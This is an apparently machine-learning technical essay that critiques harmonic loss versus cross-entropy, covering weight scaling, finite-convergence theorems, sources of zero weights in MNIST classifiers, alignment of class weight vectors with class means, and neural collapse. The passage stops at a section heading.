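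The harmonic vectors are only slightly easier to read. The first cross-entropy vector is within 4 degrees of the direction of its point and the second within 1 degree, but cross-entropy has failed to recover the lengths. Dividing each vector by its length would almost remove the difference between the harmonic and cross-entropy vectors.

The second case has five points, each its own class: (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Harmonic loss again puts the weight vectors on the points and reduces the loss to the limit of the computer's precision. With cross-entropy, the four outer classes get vectors of length 10 or more, and the model never learns to pick out the middle point. Baek and colleagues attribute this failure to the middle point not being linearly separable from the others, and they list "nonlinear separability" as a benefit of harmonic loss.

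I.e. they credit the distance formula with something that a linear classifier can't do, but this isn't right. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖²

and ‖x‖² is the same for every class. The nearest weight vector is therefore the one with the largest value of w·x − ‖w‖²/2. This is an ordinary linear score with a bias of −‖w‖²/2, so a harmonic layer divides the plane with straight lines, like any linear classifier.

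The published comparison leaves biases out of the cross-entropy layer. Without them, every class scores zero at the point (0, 0) whatever the weights are, so each gets a probability of 0.2 and the loss there is always ln 5, or 1.61. Biases remove this limit. If the weight vectors stay on the points, the outer classes have a bias of −½ and the middle class has a bias of 0, then the correct class scores ½ higher than the next highest class at all five points. Multiplying these weights and biases by 10 reduces the average loss over the five points to about 0.01, compared with at least 0.32 for the layer without biases.

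Adding biases doesn't stop the weights from growing. A bias is just the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and Soudry and colleagues point out that their results hold with this extra input included. So the second toy case does illustrate unbounded weights under cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy layer fails to find the middle point because it has no biases. In the harmonic layer, the length of each weight vector also serves as its bias, so the layer uses ten parameters where a cross-entropy layer with biases uses fifteen.

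### Does the finite-convergence theorem hold?

Baek and colleagues claim in a theorem that, on linearly separable data, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, whereas harmonic loss does. The claim about cross-entropy is correct. For harmonic loss, they argue that multiplying all inputs and weight vectors by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so once every example is nearest to its own class's vector, larger weights can't lower the loss.

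The argument fails because in a one-layer network the inputs are data, and training can't rescale them. In the one-number example, a = 0.5 already classifies the input correctly, and doubling a to 1 cuts the loss from 0.288 to zero.

The conclusion also holds for fixed inputs, but for a different reason. If one class's weight vector goes to infinity while another stays fixed, the first class's examples end up far closer to the wrong vector than to their own, and their loss grows without limit. If all the vectors go to infinity together, their distance ratios become the same for every input, so the model can do no better than one fixed guess. Any weights that do better than a fixed guess by a given amount therefore lie within a bounded region, even if the data aren't separable.

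The target is simple only when each class has a single example, as in both toy cases. One vector can't match thousands of different sevens, so the loss stays above zero and the vector becomes a compromise between them, which may or may not be close to the class mean.

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* extends the theorem to other distances but adds an invalid step to the proof. The step assumes that scaling the weights alone leaves the loss unchanged, when the weights and inputs must be scaled together. It concludes that it is enough to search among weights of total length one, where a minimum must exist, and that any multiple of that minimum is also a minimum. In the one-number example, this would make a = 2 as good as a = 1, but the loss at a = 2 is 0.288.

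Scaling the representations and the weight vectors together leaves the Euclidean harmonic loss unchanged, but scaling the representations alone generally changes it, as the same paper explains in a footnote.

### Trainable representations bring the freedom back

When a network has hidden layers, training can scale the representations and class weight vectors together. Suppose the last hidden layer is linear or uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 100 multiplies every representation by 100. If the class weight vectors grow by the same factor, every harmonic probability stays the same. For example, the loss is zero for a representation of 1 with weights 1 and −1, and also for a representation of 100 with weights 100 and −100.

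In such a network, the loss constrains the length of a class weight vector only relative to the representations of its class, so it does not fix the norm itself. Cross-entropy leaves even this relative length free. I think this is the defensible version of the claim, and it suggests dividing the norm by the typical length of a representation before comparing models. The norms that stay level in Baek and colleagues' plots come from the toy cases, where the inputs are fixed. Their small networks use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. If SiLU comes after the last hidden layer, the scaling is only approximate.

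If multiplying all the weights of the last two layers by a common factor doesn't change the loss, the training procedure sets their scale. The gradient has no component in that direction, so each step of plain gradient descent is at right angles to the current weights and, by Pythagoras' theorem, slightly increases their norm. Weight decay reduces it again, and would shrink both layers towards zero if it acted alone, because the loss doesn't oppose it. The final norm depends on the balance between step size and decay, and on the size of the initial weights.

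This also weakens a claim about generalisation. Baek and colleagues and *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* both argue that finite weights guarantee a better bound on test error, and that such a bound becomes meaningless as cross-entropy's weights go to infinity. In the second paper, the main term of the bound is proportional to R‖W‖/(γ√M), where R is the largest length of an input, ‖W‖ is the norm of the weights, M is the number of training examples, and γ is the margin, or how much closer each example is to its own class's vector than to any other.

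The margin of a cross-entropy classifier, measured in scores, grows along with its weights. Soudry and colleagues show that margin divided by norm approaches a fixed positive number, so ‖W‖/γ need not grow without limit. The harmonic version of the bound has a different problem, which is that it depends on the units of the inputs. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and the weight vectors are scaled to match, then R, ‖W‖ and γ are each multiplied by 255. The main term also becomes 255 times larger, although the classifier makes exactly the same predictions. Scaling the inputs and weight vectors down instead would make the term as small as one likes, so it can't be a valid bound in this form.

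### Normalised softmax removes scale by construction

Normalised softmax scores each class as s·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the representation and the class weight vector and s is a scale factor shared by all classes. The lengths of the stored weight vectors therefore don't affect the loss and carry no information about the classifier. They can still grow during training because, as before, a gradient step perpendicular to a weight vector lengthens it.

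The number s scales the logits, as the norm does in ordinary softmax. When ten class vectors are spread as evenly as possible, the cosine between any two is −1/9. Even if every representation points exactly along its own class's vector, the loss at s = 1 is 1.38, compared with 2.30 for guessing. At s = 30 it is almost zero. If s could be trained freely on data like these, it would grow without limit, as ordinary weights do. Usually s has to be chosen by hand, like n in harmonic loss.

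Removing length also discards information. Baek and colleagues argue that losses based only on angles do worse on their grid task because they ignore how far apart the points are. For instance, (1, 1) and (2, 2) are different grid points in the same direction from the origin. The middle point of the second toy case has no direction, so a one-layer model using normalised softmax can't compute a cosine for it. A deeper network could avoid this problem by placing the points in more dimensions.

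The table shows which uniform changes leave the probabilities the same when the factor c is not 1 and the final layer has no biases.

| Change | Cross-entropy | Harmonic (Euclidean) | Normalised softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply representations by c | different | different | same |
| Multiply class weight vectors by c | different | different | same |
| Multiply both by c | different | same | same |
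| Multiply representations by c, divide weight vectors by c | same | different | same |

### Rescaling a single unit

ReLU networks can also be rescaled one hidden unit at a time without changing any prediction. For example, a unit that receives inputs of 4 and 2 with weights 0.2 and −0.1 outputs 0.6, and with an outgoing weight of 5 it contributes 3 to a class's score. Multiplying its input weights (and any bias) by 10 gives weights of 2 and −1, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 turns the 5 into 0.5. The unit now outputs 6, and its contribution is still 3. The contribution stays the same for every input because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10.

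If the unit is in the last hidden layer of a cross-entropy network, its outgoing weights are entries of the class weight vectors. If this change divides the first unit's outgoing weights by 10, a class weight vector of (5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5). Its norm falls from 5.02 to 0.71, and its Hoyer sparsity falls from 0.77 to 0, even though Hoyer's measure ignores a vector's overall scale. Weight decay removes some of the freedom to rescale units, since the penalty is smallest when each unit's squared input weights and squared outgoing weights have the same sum.

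Under harmonic loss and normalised softmax, rescaling a unit's weights in the last hidden layer can change predictions, because stretching one coordinate of the representation alters distances and angles. Between two hidden layers, multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the final representation, and so every prediction, unchanged under any of these losses.

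## Where do zeros in the weights come from?

The evidence that harmonic loss produces sparse class weight vectors comes from one small experiment with the MNIST handwritten digits. As a proof of concept, Baek and colleagues train a one-layer classifier twice, once with cross-entropy and once with harmonic loss. Each model flattens the image and passes it through a 784 × 10 linear layer. They train for 10 epochs with batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.001. The cross-entropy model reaches 92.50% test accuracy and the harmonic model 92.49%, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set (SURF, *Linear and FCNN MNIST*).

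Baek and colleagues then draw each class's 784 weights as a picture and colour the entries below 0.01 yellow. The harmonic weights look like average images of the digits, and most of the weights near the edge are almost exactly zero. The cross-entropy weights don't look like digits, and their edges are not blank. The paper doesn't report how many cells are yellow, so its evidence for sparsity is the picture.

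Their explanation is that cross-entropy "lacks an incentive to reduce irrelevant background weights to exactly zero". That is correct, but it doesn't explain where the non-zero weights at the edge came from. They are probably left over from the random initialization.

### Pixels that are always blank

This argument follows from the two loss formulas; Baek and colleagues do not make it. Under cross-entropy, each change to a pixel's weight is proportional to the brightness of that pixel. If the pixel is blank in every training image, every change is 0, so without weight decay the weight ends training at exactly its initial value. This is also true with Adam, which computes its steps from the same gradients.

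By default, the PyTorch library draws the starting weights of a linear layer uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N, where N is the number of inputs. For 784 inputs, the range is ±1/28, or about ±0.036. The interval from −0.01 to 0.01 covers 28% of that range, so about 28% of the weights on always-blank pixels would be yellow by chance. If the colouring also included every negative weight, as the caption literally implies, about 64% of these weights would be yellow.

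Scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* suggests that if weights look unstructured, training may not have used some of them at all. Here, the unused weights form a noisy border that could mislead a viewer who assumes the model learned it, but they are otherwise harmless. Their pixels are blank in every training image, so setting the weights to zero would leave every prediction on those images unchanged. Even a fully bright pixel would change a score by at most 0.036.

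### Blanking the border under cross-entropy

If this explanation is right, initializing the weights at zero would keep them at zero for pixels that are always blank, without changing the loss. The O'Reilly tutorial on MNIST does initialize at zero, so its cross-entropy weights for those pixels stay at zero throughout training.

Weight decay would also shrink the leftover weights if it were strong enough. Baek and colleagues use a weight decay of 0.01 in their experiments on small algorithmic tasks. They train with AdamW, a version of Adam in which weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay at every step. The digit experiment runs for about 9,380 steps (ten epochs of 60,000 images in batches of 64), so at a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.01 would remove only about 9% of a border weight by the end. Shrinking a weight from 0.036 to below 0.01 in the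 same number of steps would take a decay of about 0.14.

The penalty acts much faster if it is part of the loss that Adam minimises, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. For an always-blank pixel, the penalty is the only source of gradient, so even a very weak penalty at first moves the weight by close to the full learning rate each step. The weight would fall below 0.01 within the first hundred steps.

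Neither remedy would necessarily blank the whole border, because some pixels near the edge have ink in a few training images. Suppose one pixel has ink in only one of 6,000 sevens and in no other digit. Cross-entropy raises the weight for "7" at that pixel every time the image comes up, and no other image lowers it. Adam makes these rare steps larger, because the recent gradients for that pixel are almost all zero. A harmonic weight for the same pixel should stay close to the average brightness there, which is less than 0.001. The claim about incentives therefore has some merit for pixels that rarely have ink, but the weights at always-blank pixels mostly reflect how training started.

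### Why harmonic loss pulls the same weights to zero

Under harmonic loss, a blank pixel still produces a gradient, because the distance depends on the difference between the pixel and the weight. Differentiating the loss gives the change in a class weight vector w for one image x:

- η·n(1 − p)(x − w)/d² if the image belongs to the class
- −η·n·p(x − w)/d² if it belongs to another class

Here d is the distance from x to w, and p is the probability of the class whose vector is changing. Images of that class pull the vector towards themselves, and images of other classes push it away. When a pixel is blank, x is 0 there, so images of the class move that pixel's weight towards zero and images of other classes move it away from zero.

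Whether the pull or the push is stronger depends on the distances. Suppose the ten digits are equally common, and every image has a squared distance of 40 to its own class's vector and 60 to each of the others. Averaged over the training set, the push is two-thirds (40/60) as strong as the pull. Whenever images are closer to their own class's vector than to the others, the pull is stronger and the weight moves towards zero.

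It might do so very slowly. In this example, with n = 1 and the loss averaged over each batch, plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 would remove less than 1% of the weight in 9,380 steps. It would be just as slow to turn the rest of the vector into a picture of a digit. The published pictures therefore suggest that Baek and colleagues used Adam or a similar optimiser, as they do in their other experiments. They don't name the optimiser for this one, or give the exponent, the starting weights, the weight decay or the pixel scaling.

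### Zero depends on the brightness scale

How the pixels are scaled determines whether the border weights approach zero. The harmonic weight of an always-blank pixel moves towards the pixel's value, which is 0 only if black is stored as 0. Many training programs shift and rescale the pixels first. For example, *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* subtracts 0.5 from the pixel values of digit images and divides by 0.5 for some of its networks, which turns black into −1 and white into 1. For another network, it uses the dataset's mean and standard deviation, which turns black into about −0.42. Those networks have hidden layers, so their class weight vectors don't apply to pixels directly, but the same preprocessing would work with a one-layer model.

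With black at −1, the harmonic border weights would approach −1 instead of 0. If the inputs and the weight vectors are both converted to this scale, every distance doubles and every harmonic probability stays the same. The pictures would look the same, apart from the numbers on the colour scale and the yellow marking, but the sparsity scores would change. A simplified digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones has 684 zeros and a Hoyer score of 0.67 on the original scale. On the new scale it has no zeros and a Hoyer score of 0, because every entry is either 1 or −1.

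After the shift, cross-entropy would instead change the weights for all always-blank pixels in a class's vector by the same amount at each step, because an input that is always −1 works like a bias. These changes would be equal, so the random differences between the weights would remain.

The near-zero border in the published pictures suggests that black was stored as 0 in that experiment. It also means the zeros come from the empty space around the digits at least as much as from the loss. In colour photographs, few pixels are black in almost every image of a class, so harmonic loss would probably leave few zeros in a one-layer model even if it worked equally well.

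### Adding the same vector to every class

In a softmax classifier, a zero weight doesn't mean that the model ignores the input. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every class weight vector changes nothing. Take these two sets of vectors for three classes:

| Class | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
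| C | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |

For the input (1, 1), the first set gives scores of 2, 3 and 1, and the second gives 0, 1 and −1. Both sets give probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and they also agree on every other input. The first set has five non-zero entries and the second has two. The first feature doesn't affect the probabilities in either set because its weight is the same for all three classes, but that weight is zero only in the second set.

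Statisticians routinely use this freedom. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes the usual alternative form of a softmax model, which subtracts the last class's weight vector from every class's vector. In the digit model, this would make all 784 weights for "9" exactly zero without changing any probability. The picture for "9" would be blank, and the other nine pictures would show how each digit differs from a nine. Subtracting a different digit's vector would give different pictures for the same classifier.

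Plain gradient descent never changes the part that all the vectors share, because the changes to the ten vectors add up to zero for any image. The sum of the vectors therefore keeps its random initial value. Weight decay shrinks this sum towards zero, which leads to the second set in the table. It can also remove zeros. If three classes have weights of 3, 0 and 0 for some pixel, subtracting 1 from each gives 2, −1 and −1. The sum of squares falls from 9 to 6, so weight decay pushes the weights towards the version with no zeros.

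Harmonic loss doesn't have this freedom when the inputs are fixed, because moving all the vectors by the same amount changes their distances to an image by different amounts. This is an advantage for someone who wants to read the weights, who doesn't have to choose between equivalent sets of pictures.

### Rotating the representation

In networks with hidden layers, the representation and weight vectors can also be rotated together without changing the classifier's outputs, including with harmonic loss. Suppose the representation is (3, 1) and two classes have weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), so their scores are 6 and 2. Rotating all three vectors by 45 degrees turns the representation into (1.41, 2.83) and the weight vectors into (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). The scores and distances are unchanged, but the weight vectors no longer contain any zeros.

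If the last hidden layer is linear, a researcher can build this rotation into its weights without changing the network's predictions. The researcher can also always choose a rotation that creates zeros, by turning the axes so that the first class weight vector lies along the first axis, the second lies in the plane of the first two axes, and so on. The ten vectors then have at most 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 non-zero entries, so at least 105 of the 160 weights are zero with 16 hidden units, and more than 99% of the weights are zero with 768 units.

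This method can produce a very sparse final layer without adding to what we know about the model. It works much less well when there are more classes than units. For a language model with 768 units and 50,000 tokens, it guarantees zeros in less than 1% of the weights.

ReLU limits rotation because it acts on each unit separately and never outputs a negative number. For example, rotating (3, 1) clockwise by 45 degrees gives (2.83, −1.41), which a ReLU layer can't produce. Building the rotation into the layer's weights wouldn't help, because ReLU would replace the −1.41 with 0 and change the scores. In general, a ReLU layer allows only reordering its units and rescaling them individually. SiLU also acts on each unit separately, so it rules out most rotations as well.

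Zero weights in the final layer of a ReLU network are better evidence than zero weights after a linear layer, because they at least correspond to units that the network uses.

### Zeros from an L1 penalty

None of the zeros so far result from an explicit preference for sparse weights. An L1 penalty adds such a preference by charging for the sum of the absolute weights. *Predictive analysis methods for human microbiome data with application to Parkinson’s disease* writes the penalised loss for a softmax model as

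−Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖₁

where the first sum runs over the training examples, the second runs over the classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The biases are exempt. The penalty sets the weights of less important inputs to exactly zero, so the analysis also selects which groups of microbes the model uses. A larger λ shrinks the weights more.

L1 produces exact zeros because its pull toward zero doesn't weaken as a weight gets smaller. Suppose the loss for a single weight is ½(w − 0.3)², which is lowest at w = 0.3. With an L1 penalty of 0.5|w|, the best value is 0, because moving away from zero increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss. A squared penalty of 0.5w² only halves the weight, to 0.15. If the loss is lowest at w = 2 instead, the L1 penalty reduces the weight to 1.5, and the squared penalty again halves it, to 1. L1 therefore removes small weights but only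 shrinks large ones.

Ordinary gradient descent may step back and forth across zero instead of landing on it, so programs often use a method that sets a weight to exactly zero when a step would carry it past. An L1 penalty would bring the unused border weights to zero. At a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, plain gradient descent could move a weight by 0.094 over 9,380 steps, more than enough for a weight of 0.036 to reach zero.

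The penalty also favours sparser weights among the equivalent models that the two freedoms above allow. In the softmax example, weights of 3, 0 and 0 have a smaller penalty than weights of 2, −1 and −1, because their absolute values add up to 3 instead of 4. In the rotation example, the version with zeros has the smaller penalty, because its absolute weights add up to 4 instead of 5.66.

But the result may look less like a digit. Neighbouring pixels often have ink in the same images, so a model can use one and drop the other. Suppose that in every image where one pixel has brightness 1, its neighbour has brightness 0.9, and that together they need to add 1 to a score. The L1 penalty is smallest with weights of 1 and 0, and the squared penalty with weights of about 0.55 and 0.50. Across a whole image, L1 tends to leave scattered dots where the squared penalty leaves a continuous stroke. Someone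 who wants a short list of the inputs that matter might prefer the dots, and researchers have tested sparse final layers on people for this reason.

Harmonic loss could produce more zeros without a penalty if it used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, instead of Euclidean distance. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* links Euclidean distance to class centres based on the mean, and Manhattan distance to centres based on the median. If a pixel has brightness 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 in five images of a seven, its mean is 0.4 but its median is 0. A median-based template would therefore be blank wherever fewer than half of the images have ink. This could remove noise, but also strokes that only some people write, such as the crossbar of a seven.

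## When do weight vectors coincide with class means?

Baek and colleagues describe the weight vectors of a harmonic classifier as class centres. Their evidence from the digit model is a picture of the weights, and they don't report the cosine or distance between the weights and the actual class means. They also give a proof (Theorem 3), but its conclusion holds only approximately, and only if each class is compact compared with its distance from the others.

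### Where a harmonic weight vector settles

Without weight decay, the harmonic weight vector w of a class stops moving when the pull of its own examples and the push of the others cancel. Solving for w gives

w = (Σ aᵢxᵢ − Σ bⱼxⱼ) / (Σ aᵢ − Σ bⱼ), with aᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/dᵢ² and bⱼ = pⱼ/dⱼ²

where i runs over the examples of the class and j over all other examples. As before, d is the distance from an example to w, and p is the probability that the model gives to the class of w. The coefficients add up to 1, but the examples of other classes have negative ones.

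Write m₊ for the average of the class's own examples weighted by a, m₋ for the average of the others weighted by b, and R for Σb/Σa, the total push divided by the total pull. The condition then becomes

w = m₊ + R/(1 − R) · (m₊ − m₋).

So the vector overshoots the average of its own class, on the side facing away from the other classes. If the classes are equally common and every example is at distance r from its own vector and D from each of the others, then R = r²/D². The overshoot is about 1% of the gap between m₊ and m₋ when D is ten times r, which hardly matters, but it is as large as the gap when D² is only twice r².

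In an example with four points, class A has examples at (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73), and class B has examples at (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), so the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The table gives the average harmonic loss for three placements of the two weight vectors.

| Weight vectors | Loss, n = 1 | Loss, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| On the class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0.504 | 0.169 |
| Beyond the means, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 0.456 | 0.105 |
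| On one example each, (1, 1.73) and (−1, 1.73) | 0.312 | 0.223 |

The class means are never the best choice. At (2, 0) and (−2, 0), all the forces cancel for any exponent, but with n = 1, placing a vector exactly on one of its own examples can give a better result. This is unlikely to happen in the digit model, because placing a vector on one of 6,000 different sevens would help with that seven and hardly any others.

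### Comparison with Theorem 3

According to Theorem 3, whenever the forces cancel, w is a convex combination (a weighted average with no negative weights) of the examples of its own class. The point (2, 0) is a counterexample, because every weighted average of (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73) has a first coordinate of 1.

The proof treats the other classes incorrectly. Baek and colleagues derive an average in which every example has weight 1/d², regardless of class. This leaves out the factors 1 − p and p and gives the other classes a positive sign instead of a negative one. They then drop the other classes, calling their contribution negligible "in many practical settings". It is negligible if the classes are compact and far apart, but handwritten digits in raw pixels probably aren't.

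This would be easy to check on the digit model. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, every entry in a weighted average of images also lies between 0 and 1, while an overshooting vector can have entries outside that range. Such a vector would still look like a digit, but an exaggerated one, with negative weights where other digits tend to have ink.

Even a true convex combination need not be the class mean, because it can put all its weight on a single odd-looking seven. The exponent n determines which examples count most. When an example is much closer to its own vector than to any other, 1 − p is roughly proportional to dⁿ, so its coefficient is roughly proportional to dⁿ⁻². Suppose two such examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the vector, with all the other vectors equally far away. With n = 1, the nearer example counts twice as much. With n = 2, they count equally, and the vector ends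 up near the class mean. With n = 28, the farther example would count about 67 million times as much, so the least typical members of the class would determine its vector.

### Cross-entropy vectors are combinations of examples too

Baek and colleagues contrast their theorem with cross-entropy, whose weight vectors, they write, "do not have a closed-form formula like the harmonic loss above" and are not combinations of the data in the same way. With weight decay, there is a very similar formula. Add a penalty of (λ/2)‖wₖ‖² for each class to the average loss over N examples and set the derivative to zero:

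wₖ = (1/λN) Σᵢ (yᵢₖ − pᵢₖ) xᵢ

Here yᵢₖ is 1 if example i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and pᵢₖ is the probability the model gives to class k for example i. The class's own examples therefore have positive coefficients and the others have negative ones, as in the harmonic formula. Neither formula is a closed-form solution, because the probabilities on the right depend on the weights on the left. Without weight decay, cross-entropy has no stationary point on separable data, but each gradient descent step only adds multiples of training examples, so a weight vector that starts at zero is still a linear combination of them.

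The coefficients in the two formulas have different sums. If the model has unpenalised biases, the positive and negative coefficients in the cross-entropy formula have equal totals, so wₖ is a multiple of the contrast m₊ − m₋. The averages m₊ and m₋ are now weighted by 1 − p and p respectively, so they favour the hard cases. A harmonic vector adds some of this contrast to an average of its class, which is probably the main reason it looks like a digit and a cross-entropy vector doesn't.

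In the four-point example, the cross-entropy vector for class A points exactly in the direction of its class mean. Its length depends on the penalty, as in the one-number example. With λ = 0.1 the length is 1.06, so the vector is much closer to the class mean of (1, 0) than the harmonic vector at (2, 0) is. This closeness is a coincidence, because nothing in the loss pushes the length towards 1.

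Normalised softmax gives the same sum as cross-entropy, but with every representation rescaled to length one. The sum determines the direction of wₖ, and normalisation fixes the length of wₖ, so no weight decay is needed.

In general, a cross-entropy vector lines up with its class mean when the coefficients are even. Suppose there are K equally common classes, and the model misses the true class by the same probability q on every example and spreads q equally over the wrong classes. The formula then reduces to

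wₖ = q/(λ(K − 1)) · (μₖ − μ)

where μₖ is the class mean and μ is the average of all the class means. So the vector matches the centred class mean, not the raw one. A one-layer digit model is never this even, because some images are harder than others. A deep network can make its representations even.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary image classifiers approach this state if training continues long after they have stopped making mistakes on the training images. They called it neural collapse and described it in four parts:

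- **NC1:** the representations of each class shrink to their class mean.
- **NC2:** the centred class means become equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- **NC3:** the class weight vectors become proportional to the centred class means.
- **NC4:** the network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the representation.

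They trained three types of network with cross-entropy on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each dataset had the same number of examples in every class. The networks trained for 300 or 350 epochs with weight decay but without data augmentation, such as randomly cropping or flipping the images. The measures of collapse kept improving after the training error was almost zero.

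To test NC3, Papyan and colleagues subtract the overall mean from the class means, rescale the weight matrix and the matrix of class means to the same total size, and measure the distance between them. Because of the rescaling, the result covers only direction and relative length. They also prove that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2, both for squared error and for the direction that cross-entropy weights approach on separable data.

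Neural collapse gives no reason to expect GPT-2's weight vectors to match their class means under either loss, because GPT-2 doesn't meet the theory's conditions. Spacing K classes equally takes K − 1 dimensions, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 classes, one per token, and its representations have only 768 dimensions. Its classes are also far from equally common, and its training error can't reach zero because the same opening words can have many correct continuations.

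Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of collapse, and the last layer of a fully collapsed network does have a simple geometry. However, its weight vectors contain no information about which classes are alike, because the vector for "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck". The geometry is the same for ten digits as for ten kinds of animal, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

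Baek and colleagues similarly criticize losses that demand a fixed margin between all classes, and they argue that harmonic loss lets related classes stay close. The formula partly supports this. If a network can put its representations anywhere, harmonic loss is zero whenever every representation equals its class's vector and no two vectors coincide. This requires NC1 and class vectors that equal the class means in both direction and length, but no particular spacing between classes. Whether related classes end up close together therefore depends on training.

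### Several losses share the same optimum

Neural collapse also occurs with losses other than cross-entropy. In *Are All Losses Created Equal*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) compared standard cross-entropy with squared error and two cross-entropy variants, label smoothing and focal loss. Label smoothing replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme ones, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.

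Zhou and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting called the unconstrained feature model, collapsed solutions are the only global minima for cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. Earlier work had shown the same for squared error. Instead of training the hidden layers, the model treats the representation of every training example as a set of free numbers, with penalties on the size of the representations, weights and biases. The proof uses a lower bound on the loss. For a given total lead of the true class over the other classes, these losses are smallest when all the wrong classes have the same score, which favours the symmetrical arrangement. Zhou and colleagues also prove that training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum with label smoothing, but for focal loss they prove this only near the optimum.

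The theory still doesn't imply that weight vectors equal class means. Scaling the weights up and the representations down by the same factor leaves the scores unchanged, so their relative lengths depend on the penalties. At the optimum, the total penalty on the weights equals the total penalty on the representations. If both penalties have the same strength and each class has 5,000 examples, a class weight vector is about 71 (√5,000) times as long as the corresponding representation.

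In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the four losses gave largely identical test accuracy when the network was large and trained to convergence. They conclude that if one loss does better in practice, training has stopped short of the optimum. The four losses' solutions are equivalent only up to a rotation, so two collapsed networks could still have very different numbers of near-zero weights. The proof covers losses computed from dot-product scores, so it does not apply to harmonic loss.

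### How close real networks come

Koromilas and colleagues measured how far networks trained with different losses are from collapse. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They didn't test harmonic loss.

Cross-entropy was compared with four alternatives. ETF + DR fixes the weight vectors in an equally spaced arrangement and trains only the representations. NormFace is normalised softmax, which uses vectors of length one. NTCE also uses vectors of length one, but it compares each class vector with all the examples in the batch rather than each example with all the class vectors. NONL does the same but leaves examples of the same class out of the comparison, so that they don't push each other away from their shared vector.

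Koromilas and colleagues also tested supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of examples in the same class and pushes those from different classes apart. This training produces no class weight vectors, so researchers usually train a linear classifier on the finished representations, a step called linear probing. Koromilas and colleagues suggest skipping this step and using the class means as the weight vectors.

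In each cell of the table, the first number is for CIFAR-10 and the second for CIFAR-100. The ideal values are 0 for the first two measures, and 9 and 99 for the effective rank of the class means.

| Method | Weight alignment error | Distance between examples of a class | Effective rank within classes | Effective rank of class means | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 1.05 | 22.5 / 96.4 | 8.6 / 57.1 | 94.6 / 72.1 |
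| ETF + DR | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 9.0 / 18.4 | 8.9 / 94.8 | 94.4 / 72.1 |
| NormFace | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.06 | 10.5 / 13.6 | 9.0 / 96.2 | 94.8 / 72.4 |
| NTCE | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 9.0 / 12.6 | 9.0 / 99.0 | 94.7 / 72.9 |
| NONL | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 4.0 / 11.4 | 9.0 / 99.0 | 94.9 / 73.6 |
| Contrastive, linear probing | 0.99 / 1.03 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 4.5 / 7.5 | 9.0 / 66.7 | 95.0 / 73.9 |
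| Contrastive, class means | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.34 | 4.5 / 7.5 | 9.0 / 66.7 | 95.0 / 73.9 |

The three losses that use vectors of length one come much closer to collapse than cross-entropy does. On CIFAR-100, they also matched cross-entropy's final values on four of five measures in less than 7.5% of the iterations cross-entropy needed.

Alignment has little effect on accuracy. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy averaged 72.16% and NormFace 72.32%, a difference smaller than either standard deviation, although their alignment errors are 0.83 and 0.01. NONL did clearly better, at 73.38%. The two contrastive rows have the same accuracy, even though one has the worst alignment in the table and the other is perfectly aligned by construction.

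The alignment errors of zero in the last row can't come from the published formula, which averages the squared distance from each example to its class's vector, because the examples still differ from their class mean. The column more likely compares weight vectors with class means, at least in that row.

More seriously, the formula uses raw representations, whereas neural collapse aligns the weight vectors with centred class means. In the earlier example with class means of (5, 3) and (3, 5), a perfectly collapsed network has weight vectors along (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each has a cosine of only 0.24 with the raw mean of its class, so the error would be about 1.5 even after rescaling to length one. Some of cross-entropy's 0.59 and 0.83 may therefore come from the measure itself, and some from a harmless difference in length.

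The same issue may explain why NormFace has a larger error with 10 classes than with 100. A standard ResNet's representations contain no negative numbers, so the class means can be at most 90 degrees apart. If they are all 90 degrees apart and the weight vectors match the centred means, the error is 0.10 for 10 classes and 0.01 for 100, close to the reported 0.12 and 0.01.

### Why cross-entropy stops short

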